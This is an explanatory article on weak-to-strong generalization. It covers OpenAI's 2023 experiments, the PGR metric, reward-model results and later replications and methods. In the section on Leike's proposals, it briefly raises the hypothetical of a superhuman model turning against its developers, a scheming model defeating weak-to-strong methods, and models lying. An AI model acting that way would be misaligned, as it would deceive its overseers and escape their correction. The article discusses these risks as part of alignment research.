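# Weak-to-strong generalization in reward modeling, reasoning and agentic tasks

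## The weak-to-strong setup and the role proposed for it

In weak-to-strong generalization, a capable AI model trained on labels from a less capable one can become more accurate than the model that supplied the labels. Researchers at OpenAI named this phenomenon in December 2023 while studying how to train a model on work that its human trainers cannot judge. This is a practical problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend.

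Companies steer chat assistants largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, and training reinforces the kind of answer that earned high ratings. This works as long as the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) ask what happens when they can't. They imagine an assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code. No reviewer could reliably tell whether the code is safe to run and does what the user wanted, or whether the assistant answers questions about it honestly. People would still rate the assistant's work, but some of their ratings would be wrong, and nobody would know which.

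Jan Leike, a co-author of that paper, prefers to think about hard tasks instead of smart models. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike (2024) reduces the problem to a yes-or-no question that has a true answer we can't access. Examples include whether one reply is better than another, whether a statement is true, and whether an AI agent harmed someone during a long series of actions. Companies can pay people to answer such questions for now, but he expects that to stop working.

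### A small model in place of the human

Experiments on this are difficult because if nobody can grade the work, nobody can tell whether a training method succeeded. Burns and colleagues avoid this problem by using tasks for which they already have the right answers. A small model stands in for the human, and a larger model stands in for the superhuman system. They withhold the right answers from the larger model during training and use them afterwards to grade its work.

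Both models start out pretrained, meaning they have learned only to predict large amounts of text. The experimenters then do three finetuning runs, training a model further each time on a small dataset for one task.

1. **The weak supervisor.** The experimenters finetune the small model on correct labels for half of the training data. It then labels the other half, with some mistakes.
2. **The strong student.** They finetune the large model on those weak labels. In the simplest version, naive finetuning, the student trains on all of them with no correction for errors.
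3. **The strong ceiling.** They finetune a fresh copy of the same large model on correct labels, to find out how well it could have done.

On most tasks the weak labels are probabilities, such as an 80% chance of "yes", rather than single answers. The models all came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest used roughly ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. The experiments are quick to repeat because no humans take part, and they work with any pair of models and any task that comes with answers. Researchers still use the design. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) presents the same three steps as the usual pipeline, and *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the comparison.

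Burns and colleagues describe the strong ceiling as everything the strong model knows. This slightly overstates it, because the ceiling is the performance the strong model reaches after finetuning on correct labels, and a better training recipe might improve on that.

To compare results across tasks they define the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{strong student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

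Suppose the weak supervisor gets 60% of test questions right, the strong ceiling 80%, and the strong student 65%. The student has closed 5 points of a 20-point gap, so PGR is 5/20, or 0.25. PGR would be 0 if the student got 60%, 1 if it got 80%, and −0.2 if it got 56%, which is worse than its supervisor. Negative values also occur in practice. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports image experiments in which the weak supervisor labeled pictures unlike those it had trained on, and the student did worse than its supervisor for 11 of 19 kinds of image corruption.

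PGR is easy to misread because it is a ratio. If the supervisor scores 78% and the ceiling is 80%, a student that scores 79% has a PGR of 0.5, but its one-point gain over the supervisor may be noise. A high PGR also doesn't mean the model is reliable. If the ceiling is 70%, a student that recovers the whole gap still gets 30% of the questions wrong.

### Reward models and pairwise preferences

Burns and colleagues tested weak-to-strong generalization on text classification, chess puzzles and reward modeling. Reward modeling is the closest of the three to how companies align chat assistants. People can't rate every answer an assistant produces during training, so the company first collects preference data, which pairs each prompt with two or more answers and a record of which one a person judged better. It trains a reward model to predict those judgments, then trains the assistant to produce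 answers that the reward model scores highly. Errors in the reward model therefore directly affect what the assistant learns.

The usual way to turn comparisons into scores goes back to a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry. Nathan Lambert's textbook, the RLHF Book's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, starts from the assumption that every item has some hidden strength *p*, and that a judge picks item *i* over item *j* with probability *p*ᵢ/(*p*ᵢ + *p*ⱼ). Writing each strength as the exponential of a score *r* gives, for two answers *a* and *b* to a prompt *x*:

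$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,a)}}{e^{r(x,a)} + e^{r(x,b)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,a) - r(x,b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The probability that the judge prefers *a* depends only on the difference between the two scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal, about 73% when *a* scores one point higher, and about 88% when *a* scores two points higher.

Training adjusts the model so that the preferred answer tends to get the higher score. The penalty for each pair is −log σ(*r*(preferred) − *r*(rejected)), which *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) describes as the default objective for this kind of data. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.31 when the preferred answer scores one point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 when it scores one point lower.

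In the weak-to-strong version, the weak supervisor is a small reward model that labels each pair of answers with its Bradley–Terry probability. The student trains to match that probability. The student's accuracy is the share of test pairs in which it gives the higher score to the answer people preferred, so random guessing gets 50%.

Correctness is less well defined for preference data than for arithmetic, because the labels record human judgments. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that two reasonable annotators may disagree and that a labeler may reward confidence in a wrong answer. The strong ceiling on this task is a model that predicts human choices well, but even an ideal model will miss some of those choices where people disagree.

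Picking the better of two answers is a classification task, in which the model chooses from a short fixed list. With two options and one right answer, a student that departs from a wrong label must choose the right one. In a generative task, such as writing out a solution to a mathematics problem, a model can depart from a flawed example in many ways, and most of them are also wrong. Chess was the only generative task in the 2023 experiments, and its output was a single move. Burns and colleagues left complicated generative tasks for later work.

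Acting over many steps adds another difficulty, because an early mistake changes the situations an agent meets later. An agent operating a website, for example, repeatedly takes an action and observes the result. The full sequence of observations and actions is called a trajectory. A weak supervisor might supply whole trajectories for the student to learn from, or only judge finished ones. Judging them is again classification, as in Leike's question about whether an agent harmed someone, even though the behavior being judged is much more complex than a choice between two options.

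### Elicitation and imitation

Training rewards the student for agreeing with the weak labels, so it isn't obvious that it should ever outperform its teacher. It might, because of what it learned in pretraining. A model that can write complicated code has presumably also learned how to tell whether code follows an instruction. The weak labels then only need to indicate which of the student's existing abilities the task requires, and a rough indication may be enough. Alignment researchers call this elicitation.

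The student may learn to predict what its supervisor would say, including the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues note that naive finetuning on unlimited data should produce this result, with a PGR of zero. *On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence* (2025) derives the same limit for a broad family of training objectives. Real training runs use finite data, so the outcome depends on whether the student learns the task before it learns the errors.

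That in turn depends on the kind of errors the supervisor makes. In one test on science questions, Burns and colleagues built weak classifiers that used only some of the features available to the student, so that the student could reproduce every weak mistake. The student barely improved on its supervisor. They then randomly flipped some correct labels until the accuracy matched that of the weak classifiers. These errors had no pattern to learn, and the student became much more accurate than its labels.

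A more direct test made copying trivial by adding a sentence to every prompt that stated the weak supervisor's answer. Average PGR under naive finetuning fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. With an extra training term meant to discourage copying, PGR fell from about 0.8 on the original tasks to about 0.05.

The worry behind these artificial conditions is realistic. In the main experiments, larger students copied their supervisors' errors less than smaller students did, perhaps because pretrained models have trouble fitting the particular mistakes of other, smaller models. Human mistakes may be much easier to fit, because a future model will have trained on an enormous amount of human writing and could be very good at predicting what a human rater will say, including the rater's mistakes. Burns and colleagues concede that this may make their results look too optimistic.

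They also raise the concern that pretraining text contains human answers to many questions like the ones in their tests, which may have made the relevant knowledge unusually easy to elicit. No one has written down superhuman answers. As a partial check, they ran an image experiment with AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, as the supervisor. The student was a simple classifier on top of DINO, a vision model trained on images without category labels. AlexNet scored 56.6%, the student 64.2% and the ceiling 74.9%, for a PGR of about 0.42. This suggests that elicitation can work for abilities that weren't spelled out in the pretraining data, at least in image classification.

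On language tasks the student beat its teacher almost everywhere, though only slightly on the preference data for ChatGPT.

### Where Leike would use it

Scalable oversight is another approach to the same problem. In a LessWrong post, Ansh Radhakrishnan and colleagues write that it tries to make the supervision as strong as the model being supervised, while weak-to-strong methods accept weak labels and try to make the model generalize well from them. The typical scalable oversight tools are AI critics that point out flaws, debates between two models in front of a human judge, and schemes that break a large task into pieces a person can check. Most of these rely on answers being easier to check than to produce.

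In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* (2023), a companion to the OpenAI paper, Leike suggests a division of labor between the two. People would use scalable oversight wherever they can supervise a model with AI help, and rely on generalization where they cannot. The cases he has in mind for generalization are tasks where evaluation is no easier than generation, deployment conditions that differ from training, and tasks with very little supervision data.

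Leike also lists seven other combinations. In some, raters produce better labels by comparing answers with an AI assistant's help or by judging debates, and the strongest available model learns to extend their judgments to new cases. Another splits a task into the smallest possible pieces and has a weak-to-strong reward model supervise them. Leike would also consider applying weak-to-strong training directly to the assistant, before or after a round of scalable oversight. The remaining two use one method to check the other. Developers could train a model with scalable oversight and evaluate it with a weak-to-strong reward model, or train it with the weak-to-strong reward model and ask people with AI assistants to look for faults.

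Radhakrishnan and colleagues describe a more concrete procedure. A rater asks a model to criticize both of its answers, picks one, and records how confident they are in the choice. The reward model then trains only on the comparisons the rater was confident about.

Leike and Burns and colleagues aim to align a model that can do alignment research, which would then work on aligning its successors. In 2023, Leike made what he called a rough educated guess that such a model might be up to four orders of magnitude of effective pretraining compute above human level. Naive weak-to-strong training might cover one of those orders of magnitude, the relative ease of evaluation another one or two, and scalable oversight or other techniques the rest.

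Labels are also hardest to get for research. In his 2024 talk, Leike gave "is this good alignment research?" as an example of a question that often has no ground truth. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) classes much of this research as "fuzzy" tasks, which lack clear criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Leike, now at Anthropic, reported that much of a year's work on scalable oversight had brought little progress on hard fuzzy tasks. He did not think this had to block automated research, because people can still read and understand what a human-level AI researcher does.

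Leike had a serious reservation about his own proposal from the start. On a task that nobody can evaluate, developers who rely on weak-to-strong training are taking what he called a "leap of faith on generalization", and he wrote, "Personally I am not a fan." They may have plenty of evidence from other tasks, and perhaps a few very expensive spot checks on this one. But a superhuman model would probably recognize the situation too, and Leike thought this would be a natural moment for it to turn against its developers. The plan in the OpenAI paper avoids part of this danger by assuming that pretrained models have no long-term goals of their own to hide. Radhakrishnan and colleagues could not see how to gain much confidence that weak-to-strong methods would work on an actively scheming model.

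Several of Leike's combinations call for a reward model trained with weak-to-strong methods. He noted that in 2023 his team had not yet studied whether such a reward model stays accurate when another model is optimized to score well on it, a gap that an experiment could fill. He was more comfortable using weak-to-strong methods as one of several checks for lying, which requires less trust. For this check, developers can train copies of a model on human labels with these methods and compare the copies' answers with the original's.

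## The 2023 experiment on ChatGPT preference data

OpenAI's Superalignment team published its weak-to-strong experiments on December 14, 2023. The company had formed the team earlier that year to find ways for people to control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Burns and colleagues released their code with the results, and OpenAI offered $10 million in grants to outside researchers. OpenAI kept the ChatGPT preference data private, so only it could rerun the part of the study that most resembled its own work on chat assistants.

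### Models and data

The models shared GPT-4's general architecture and pretraining data and differed mainly in size. The "GPT-2-level" supervisor that Burns and colleagues describe is a small model from this series, not the GPT-2 that OpenAI released.

The tasks in the 22 text classification datasets included judging ethics, common sense, sentiment, and whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers turned all of them into yes-or-no questions. For example, they split a multiple-choice science question into several items, each pairing the question with one candidate answer for the model to classify as correct or incorrect. They kept "yes" and "no" items about equal in number, so guessing scores 50%.

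In the chess task, the model read the moves of a game up to a puzzle position and had to write the best next move. The supervisor trained on 50,000 puzzles with correct solutions. The student trained on another 50,000 with the supervisor's moves as labels, and 5,000 more served as the test set. All the models had seen chess games in pretraining, but the moves people played in those games often weren't the best ones.

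The preference data was a mixture of datasets that OpenAI had used to train ChatGPT's reward models. The student trained on the weak labels for one epoch.

The researchers checked their methods against the true labels many times during development, which risks overfitting the methods to the evaluation. To guard against this, they held out GPT-4 and about half of the classification datasets throughout the project.

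### Results of naive finetuning

On text classification, the median student recovered more than 20% of the gap between its supervisor and the strong ceiling, even when the student had many orders of magnitude more compute than the supervisor. Recovery rose with supervisor size and with student size, and the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. The rise with student size is more encouraging for alignment, because models will keep improving while their human supervisors stay much the same.

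In chess, larger students recovered a smaller share of the gap with the same supervisor. Students only slightly larger than their supervisors could recover more than 40%, but the smallest supervisors produced almost no improvement. Some students with very weak supervisors played worse than the same models did without finetuning.

On the preference data, students usually recovered about 10% of the performance gap. They almost never recovered more than 20%, even when supervisor and student were close in size. A smaller size difference helped much more in chess.

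Recovering 10% of this gap is a very small improvement because accuracies on the preference task all lie between roughly 60% and 72%. Suppose the supervisor picks the preferred answer in 62% of pairs and the ceiling, a model trained on the human labels, does so in 70%. A student that recovers 10% of this 8-point gap scores 62.8%. Over 1,000 comparisons, it makes 372 mistakes, compared with 380 for its supervisor and 300 for the ceiling model. Recovering 20% would reduce its mistakes to 364. On a classification dataset where the supervisor scores 60% and the ceiling is 90%, recovering 10% would add 3 points.

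With 10,000 test pairs, the standard error of each accuracy would be about half a percentage point, so a single gain of 0.8 points could easily be noise. But students beat their supervisors across almost all combinations of model sizes, which makes the effect more believable than a single gain would. It is still far too small to make weak supervision a practical substitute for good labels.

### Copying and overfitting

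The researchers also measured how often the student gave the same answer as its supervisor. After naive finetuning, agreement was high on all three kinds of task and often well above the supervisor's accuracy, which can only happen if the student repeats some of the supervisor's mistakes.

Suppose, for illustration, that the supervisor with 62% accuracy and the student with 62.8% agree on 85 of every 100 preference pairs. To end up 0.8 points ahead, the student must be right on about 7.9 of the other 15 and wrong on about 7.1. It would then be right in only about 53% of its disagreements with the supervisor, which is barely better than chance.

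The student copied more of its supervisor's errors as training went on. When the two models were close in size, the student's accuracy on the preference task typically rose throughout training. With larger gaps, it often rose at first and then fell, well before the student had finished its first pass through the data. The student was learning the general pattern of its supervisor's errors and applying it to new pairs. This differs from the usual form of overfitting, in which a model memorizes examples it sees repeatedly, because the student had seen each example at most once.

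The same decline appeared on the classification datasets, so overfitting alone can't explain the poor result on preferences. Burns and colleagues listed the difference between the classification and preference results as an open question.

### The confidence loss

Their most successful remedy rewards the student for trusting its own answers. Ordinary training minimizes the cross-entropy between the student's prediction and the weak label, a penalty that grows as the two move apart. The confidence loss adds another cross-entropy term that compares the student's prediction with a rounded version of itself:

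$$L_{\text{conf}} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x), f_w(x)\big) + \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x), \hat f_t(x)\big)$$

Here *f*(*x*) is the student's probability that the answer to question *x* is "yes", and *f*<sub>w</sub>(*x*) is the supervisor's. The student's rounded prediction *f̂*<sub>t</sub>(*x*) is 1 if *f*(*x*) is above a threshold *t*, and 0 otherwise. The weight α sets how much this rounded prediction counts.

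This is equivalent to training on a blended label, (1 − α)·*f*<sub>w</sub>(*x*) + α·*f̂*<sub>t</sub>(*x*). Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3, the student gives it 0.9, and α is 0.75. The student's prediction rounds to 1, so the blended label is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825. Naive finetuning would push the student toward 0.3 and the answer "no", while the confidence loss pushes it toward 0.825, so it still answers "yes" with slightly less certainty.

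The researchers started α at zero so that the student would learn the task from its supervisor before its own predictions were given weight. They raised α over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. They also set the threshold so that exactly half of the examples in each batch rounded to "yes". This relies on knowing that the two answers are equally common, and it is only practical when there are few possible answers. The balancing made little difference on most datasets but helped a lot in a few cases.

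With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised median recovery on text classification from about 25% to nearly 80%. On many datasets the student came close to the ceiling. In the announcement, Burns and colleagues wrote that GPT-4 supervised by a GPT-2-level model typically performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The confidence loss made smaller students slightly worse, and it reduced accuracy on some datasets.

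The improvement came mainly from the student copying fewer of the mistakes in the weak labels. In a few cases, the student matched the true labels more often than it matched the weak labels it had trained on.

The method "still doesn't work on ChatGPT preference data", according to the announcement, which gives no figure. Making a student more confident when it disagrees with its supervisor only helps if the student is right in most of those cases.

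### Bootstrapping through intermediate models

Another remedy replaces one large jump in model size with several small ones. A small model labels data for a slightly larger one, which then labels data for a still larger one, and so on. Alignment researchers had discussed this idea for years as a way for people to align a slightly superhuman system, which would then help align the next.

Burns and colleagues tested bootstrapping on chess, with two intermediate models between the first supervisor and the final student and 50,000 new puzzles at each step. It helped the largest students most. Their accuracy kept rising with size, whereas it had leveled off under naive finetuning.

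In preliminary runs, bootstrapping brought small gains on text classification and none on reward modeling. The researchers thought this made sense. Small steps help in chess because recovery there is much better when the gap between supervisor and student is small. On preference data, recovery was poor at every gap size, so small steps had no advantage.

That explanation seems incomplete, because even small gains at each step should add up. Suppose the supervisor is again at 62% and the three larger models have ceilings of 65%, 68% and 70%. If each student recovers 10% of the gap between its teacher and its ceiling, the last one reaches about 63.6%, compared with 62.8% for a single jump. Either the later steps recovered less than 10%, perhaps because the students had inherited errors that were easy to pass on, or the improvement was too small to see in preliminary runs.

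### Generative finetuning

The remedy that did help with preferences was to train the student on the conversations themselves before training it on any weak labels. The student learned to predict the text of the assistant's answers, as in pretraining. The researchers included every answer in the dataset, even those that people had ranked worst, but left out the rankings.

The idea is to make the task more salient to the model, meaning closer to something it already represents clearly. Pretraining alone may rarely require a model to compare two replies from an assistant. In the conference version of the paper, Burns and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason for the poor result. Training on such replies first might make the comparison easier to learn, even from bad labels.

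Generative finetuning also improves a reward model trained on correct labels, so the researchers applied it to the strong ceiling as well. Otherwise, PGR would have been too high because only the student would have had the extra training. Even against the higher ceiling, PGR rose by about 10 to 20 percentage points. It also rose when the weak supervisors received the extra training.

This method is legitimate in that it needs no correct labels, but the experiment may overstate how well it works. Some of the answers in the dataset could have come from people or from models stronger than the student, and training on them might have taught the student what a good answer looks like. Collecting answers only from weaker models would remove this problem, but the researchers left that for later work.

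### Stopping early

Students with much weaker supervisors got better and then worse during training. Stopping at the best point typically added about 5 percentage points of PGR on the preference data. Combined with generative finetuning, stopping there brought PGR to roughly 30 to 40%, which Burns and colleagues call competitive with their results on classification and chess.

The 30 to 40% figure comes from stopping training when the student's accuracy against the human preferences was highest, which is impossible on a task without correct labels. The researchers call this "cheating" and present the result as an estimate of how much better a perfect stopping rule could do.

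The paper acknowledges that its best accuracies may be slightly too high because the researchers chose the stopping point by test accuracy and then reported the accuracy at that point. Each measurement contains some noise, and the highest of many measurements tends to be one that noise has raised.

A developer could instead use agreement with the weak labels to decide when to stop training. The classification experiments did this, and their results suggest that it captures only part of the benefit. Stopping with the true labels gave a PGR about 15 points higher than training to the end and about 10 points higher than stopping with the weak labels. A small set of expert labels would allow a better stopping rule, but the developer would then have some trustworthy supervision on the task, which is an easier problem than the one the experiment was designed to study.

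Without early stopping, generative finetuning leaves PGR on preferences at about 20 to 30%, which would be a gain of about 2 points in the made-up example with an 8-point gap. The conference version of the paper lists "poor performance on the RM [reward modeling] setting even with our best methods" among its limitations.

### Other attempts

The researchers tried many other techniques in less depth, mostly on the classification datasets. They penalized large weights in the student, updated only a small part of each layer, averaged the weights over training, and used loss functions designed for noisy labels. None significantly improved the results. The researchers did not tune each technique carefully, so better versions might still work.

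One of the weaker results is relevant to Radhakrishnan and colleagues' proposal to train a reward model only on comparisons the rater felt sure about. The researchers kept only the 5 to 20% of weak labels that the supervisor was most confident in. This helped when the weak labels were very bad, at around 60% accuracy, but stopped helping once they reached 70 to 80%. Weak labels on the preference data were near the bottom of that range, which would make the technique worth trying there, but the reported observations come from text classification and chess.

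The researchers also tried prompting the student instead of finetuning it. They put five examples with weak labels into the prompt and asked the student to continue the pattern. On seven classification datasets, prompting worked poorly for small students but matched or beat naive finetuning for the largest. Finetuning with the confidence loss generally still did better than prompting. The researchers suspected that the test overstated how well prompting works, because the models had probably seen similar questions in pretraining.

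A further experiment suggests that a student can learn more from weak labels than its answers show. The researchers used correct labels to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. Across a subset of the classification datasets, the probe averaged 72% accuracy on the pretrained model and 78% on a model first finetuned on weak labels, which was noticeably better than the finetuned model's own answers. Finetuning on correct labels gave 82%. Training on weak labels had apparently made the right answer easier to find in the model's activations, even where the model gave the wrong one. The probe needed correct labels, however, so this too falls short of a usable method.

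They also looked at supervision that is accurate but limited to easy cases, which may be closer to what people can offer. Chess puzzles have difficulty ratings on the Elo scale used for chess players. Models trained on correct solutions to puzzles rated below a cutoff, which varied from 800 to 1300, played well on the test set as a whole. On puzzles rated 2000 or above, they did no better than the same models without finetuning, and sometimes did slightly worse. On the language tasks, large models often did well after training only on easy examples, though adding harder ones generally improved accuracy.

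### What the team did not test

Burns and colleagues measured how often the reward model picked the answer that people preferred, but they did not use it to train a chat assistant.

That omission matters because an accuracy test uses a fixed set of answers, whereas during reinforcement learning the assistant keeps producing new ones, and training favors those the reward model scores highest. If the reward model overrates a certain kind of bad answer, the assistant will tend to produce more answers of that kind, even if they were too rare in the test set to affect the reward model's accuracy. A reward model with 65% accuracy could therefore be more useful than one with 66%, depending on which errors each makes. The researchers left this for future work.

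They also did not test people as weak supervisors. One check they proposed was to have third-graders supervise the strongest available models and see whether the results were similar.

### EleutherAI's replication

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, repeated OpenAI's classification experiments. The supervisor was Qwen1.5 0.5B, which has half a billion parameters, and the student was Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion. The group used 25 datasets, including OpenAI's 22. All the models were nearly perfect on four of them, which left no gap to recover. The student beat its supervisor on all of the other 21.

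EleutherAI's scores aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's, because OpenAI measured accuracy and EleutherAI measured the area under the ROC curve. This is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen "yes" item a higher score than a randomly chosen "no" item. But the basic effect does not depend on OpenAI's private models.

The group was less successful when it tried to strengthen weak-to-strong generalization. In one attempt, it had the student relabel its own training data, then trained a fresh copy of the same model on the new labels. If the student is better than its supervisor, its labels should be better too, and a copy that imitated them perfectly would perform as well as the student. Two rounds of this did not consistently improve performance.

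The confidence loss did better than ordinary training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average improvement was small enough that chance could plausibly explain it (p = 0.135 in a one-sided t-test). EleutherAI had expected little improvement because, in OpenAI's results, the confidence loss makes a large difference only when the student is far larger than the supervisor. EleutherAI estimated that its two models were too close in size for that.

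The paper also tested two variants. One penalized the student for uncertainty without rounding its predictions, and the other trained the student only on examples where it was still unsure. Neither was convincingly better than ordinary training.

Simple classifiers trained on the student's internal activations, using the weak labels, did worse. The group used them in three ways: to answer the test questions directly, to discard the 10% of training examples where their predictions differed most from the supervisor's labels, and to produce new labels for the student. They occasionally beat the ordinary student but did badly on many datasets.

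EleutherAI suggests that ordinary weak-to-strong training may already bring out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks. That is possible for two models this close in size, but it can't be true of the widest gaps OpenAI tested, where the confidence loss raised recovery from about 25% to nearly 80%. EleutherAI also cautions that its negative results may not apply to larger models.

Because the results varied so much between datasets, the group concluded that a developer can't assume a method that worked on one task will work on the next, and needs labels more reliable than ordinary human judgment to check. OpenAI's researchers had such labels for preferences and used them to find the best stopping point.

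*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) used a similar setup, pairing four weak models with three strong ones on 15 of OpenAI's language tasks. Two of the original researchers, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jan Leike, returned to chat preferences in a 2026 paper with Wen and colleagues. They got a PGR of at most 0.23 from earlier methods tuned by hand, and 0.97 from methods that Claude agents developed.

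## Reward models tested on preference data from another source

OpenAI's 2023 experiment tested reward models on the same kind of comparisons they had trained on. In use, a reward model also has to score answers unlike those in its training data. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measured how well weak-to-strong reward models perform under this distribution shift. It used public models and datasets, unlike OpenAI's preference experiment.

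### Six datasets and two model families

Three of the datasets, Anthropic Helpful, HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback, record which of two answers is more helpful. The other three, Anthropic Harmless, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL, are about harmlessness. Datasets about the same quality still differ in answer length and in who judged the answers. The preferred answer averages 56 tokens (words or pieces of words) in Anthropic Helpful and 389 in HelpSteer3. People made the comparisons in Anthropic Helpful, while the labels treated as true in UltraFeedback come from GPT-4's ratings.

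The weak supervisor trained on true labels for half of each training set and labeled the other half for the student, as in OpenAI's design. Llama 3.2 1B supervised Llama 3.1 8B, and Qwen3 1.7B supervised Qwen3 8B. Each student was tested on its own dataset and on the other two of the same kind, which neither it nor its supervisor had trained on. This gives 12 same-dataset results and 24 transfer results for each training method, all averaged over three random seeds.

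Accuracy can fall sharply on another dataset. After naive finetuning on HelpSteer3, the Llama student picked the preferred answer in 75.7% of HelpSteer3 pairs but only 54.4% of Anthropic Helpful pairs.

### When the teacher and the ceiling nearly tie

One of the PGR values in this study is 1,537.5%. It belongs to a Qwen student that trained on PKU-SafeRLHF with the confidence loss. The teacher scored 87.97%, the ceiling 88.05% and the student 89.20%:

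$$\text{PGR} = \frac{89.20 - 87.97}{88.05 - 87.97} = \frac{1.23}{0.08} = 15.375$$

The test set has 1,222 pairs, so the gap of 0.08 points between teacher and ceiling is about one pair. If the ceiling model had made two more mistakes, the same student would have had a PGR of about −1,500%.

A small gap can also make the PGR of a mild failure worse than that of a severe one. With a method called SEAM, a Llama student fell 15.7 points below its teacher on HelpSteer3, for a PGR of −295%. A Qwen student fell only 3.4 points below its teacher on Anthropic Helpful, but its PGR was −1,315%.

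Mallen, Brumley and colleagues ran into this problem as early as 2023, when they used a version of PGR to score linear probes in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. On one dataset the floor and the ceiling both rounded to 0.64, and PGR ranged from −23.80 to 5.38 depending on the method. They therefore averaged the underlying scores before taking the ratio, which keeps one tiny gap from dominating the average.

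The ceiling, a model trained on true labels, can score below the teacher. In *Strong Empowered and Aligned Weak Mastered Annotation for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2025), which introduced SEAM, the teacher scored 54.2% on the SafeRLHF dataset and the ceiling scored 50.3%. Under the usual formula, a student at 49.7% would have a PGR of 1.15, and a worse student would have a higher one. Li and colleagues instead divide by the absolute size of the gap between teacher and ceiling, which gives the ceiling itself a PGR of −100%.

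Le and colleagues still report PGR but rely mainly on differences in accuracy. Let *A*<sub>w</sub>(*S*, *T*) be the accuracy on dataset *T* of the weak teacher trained on dataset *S*, and *A*<sub>m</sub>(*S*, *T*) that of its student. The raw gain, which they take from Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur's *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024), is the student's lead over its teacher on the source dataset. The out-of-distribution gain is its lead on a different dataset:

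$$\text{WRG} = A_m(S,S) - A_w(S,S), \qquad \text{AOG} = A_m(S,T) - A_w(S,T)$$

A net transfer score then subtracts any loss on the source dataset:

$$\text{NTS} = \text{AOG} - \max\big(0,\; A_w(S,S) - A_m(S,S)\big)$$

For example, the Llama student that lost 15.67 points on HelpSteer3 under SEAM beat its teacher by 9.95 points on Anthropic Helpful. Its net transfer score is 9.95 − 15.67 = −5.72. Whether this score is a fair summary depends on where a developer plans to use the model.

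These measures stay stable when the gap is small, but they don't account for how much improvement was possible. For example, a one-point gain closes the whole gap if the ceiling is one point above the teacher, but only a tenth of it if the ceiling is ten points above.

### Gains on the same dataset and on others

The averages below, in percentage points above the weak teacher, come from the accuracies that Le and colleagues report. The last row shows the same 8B model trained on the source dataset's true labels.

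| Training method | Gain on the same dataset | Gain on other datasets | Transfers where the student fell below its teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive finetuning | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1 of 24 |
| Confidence loss | 0.7 | 2.5 | 5 of 24 |
| SEAM | −6.5 | 0.8 | 11 of 24 |
| ANCHOR | 2.3 | 3.4 | 1 of 24 |
| True labels | 2.2 | 3.6 | 1 of 24 |

Naive finetuning does better in these figures than the paper's title suggests. Students lose accuracy on unfamiliar data, but their teachers lose more, so the students' average lead doubles. Only one naive student scored below its teacher on another dataset, by 0.04 points.

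Le and colleagues also compare each student with a strong model trained on true labels from the dataset used for the test. When tested on a dataset they were not trained on, naive students score 6.4 points lower than that model on average. Most of this gap comes from the change of dataset, since 5.2 points would remain even if the students had trained on true labels from their own source. Weak labels account for the other 1.15 points, which is close to the 1.0-point loss they cause when the training and test data come from the same dataset.

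Some transfers are much worse than the average. For the Llama student trained on HelpSteer3, using weak labels instead of true labels lowered its score by 3.6 points on that dataset and 6.6 points on Anthropic Helpful. Testing only on HelpSteer3 would have understated the loss on Anthropic Helpful by nearly half. But with the confidence loss, the same student scored 2.1 points below its teacher on HelpSteer3 and 8.1 points above it on Anthropic Helpful.

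Differences of about one point in single results deserve little weight. HelpSteer3 has 915 test pairs, so an accuracy near 75% has a standard error of about 1.4 points. The averages over 12 and 24 results are more reliable.

SEAM performed poorly here, although it had worked for its inventors. In SEAM, the strong model writes out how two answers compare on principles such as objectivity or privacy, and the weak model reads this and chooses between the answers. This gives the weak model knowledge it lacks without leaving the final choice to the strong model, which has not been aligned yet. When Li and colleagues used a 1.5B Qwen2 model to supervise a 7B one, average accuracy on the datasets the students had trained on was 60.1% with SEAM, compared with 56.0% with naive finetuning.

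However, their weak supervisor averaged only 54.5%, so its accuracy had little room to fall. The teachers in Le and colleagues' experiments scored between 69% and 89% on their own datasets. Reasoning from general principles may have overridden what these teachers had learned about the preferences in each dataset.

### How ANCHOR limits drift

Le and colleagues suspect that training on weak labels from one dataset makes the student's internal features more specific to that dataset. The idea builds on *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022), in which Kumar and colleagues found that finetuning a whole network could do worse than training a simple classifier on its frozen features when the test data differed greatly from the training data. Finetuning changes features more for inputs that resemble the training data than for other inputs.

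Le and colleagues' remedy, Representation Anchoring or ANCHOR, lets the features change but adds a penalty for moving them far:

1. Before training, make a frozen copy of the pretrained strong model.
2. For each pair of answers, run both the student and the frozen copy on each answer.
3. At the last layer, each model represents every token as a list of *d* numbers, called a hidden state. Take the squared difference between the two models' hidden states and average it over the tokens of the answer, ignoring those of the prompt.
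4. Add the results for the two answers, multiply by a small constant λ, and add this to the usual penalty for disagreeing with the weak label.
5. After training, discard the frozen copy.

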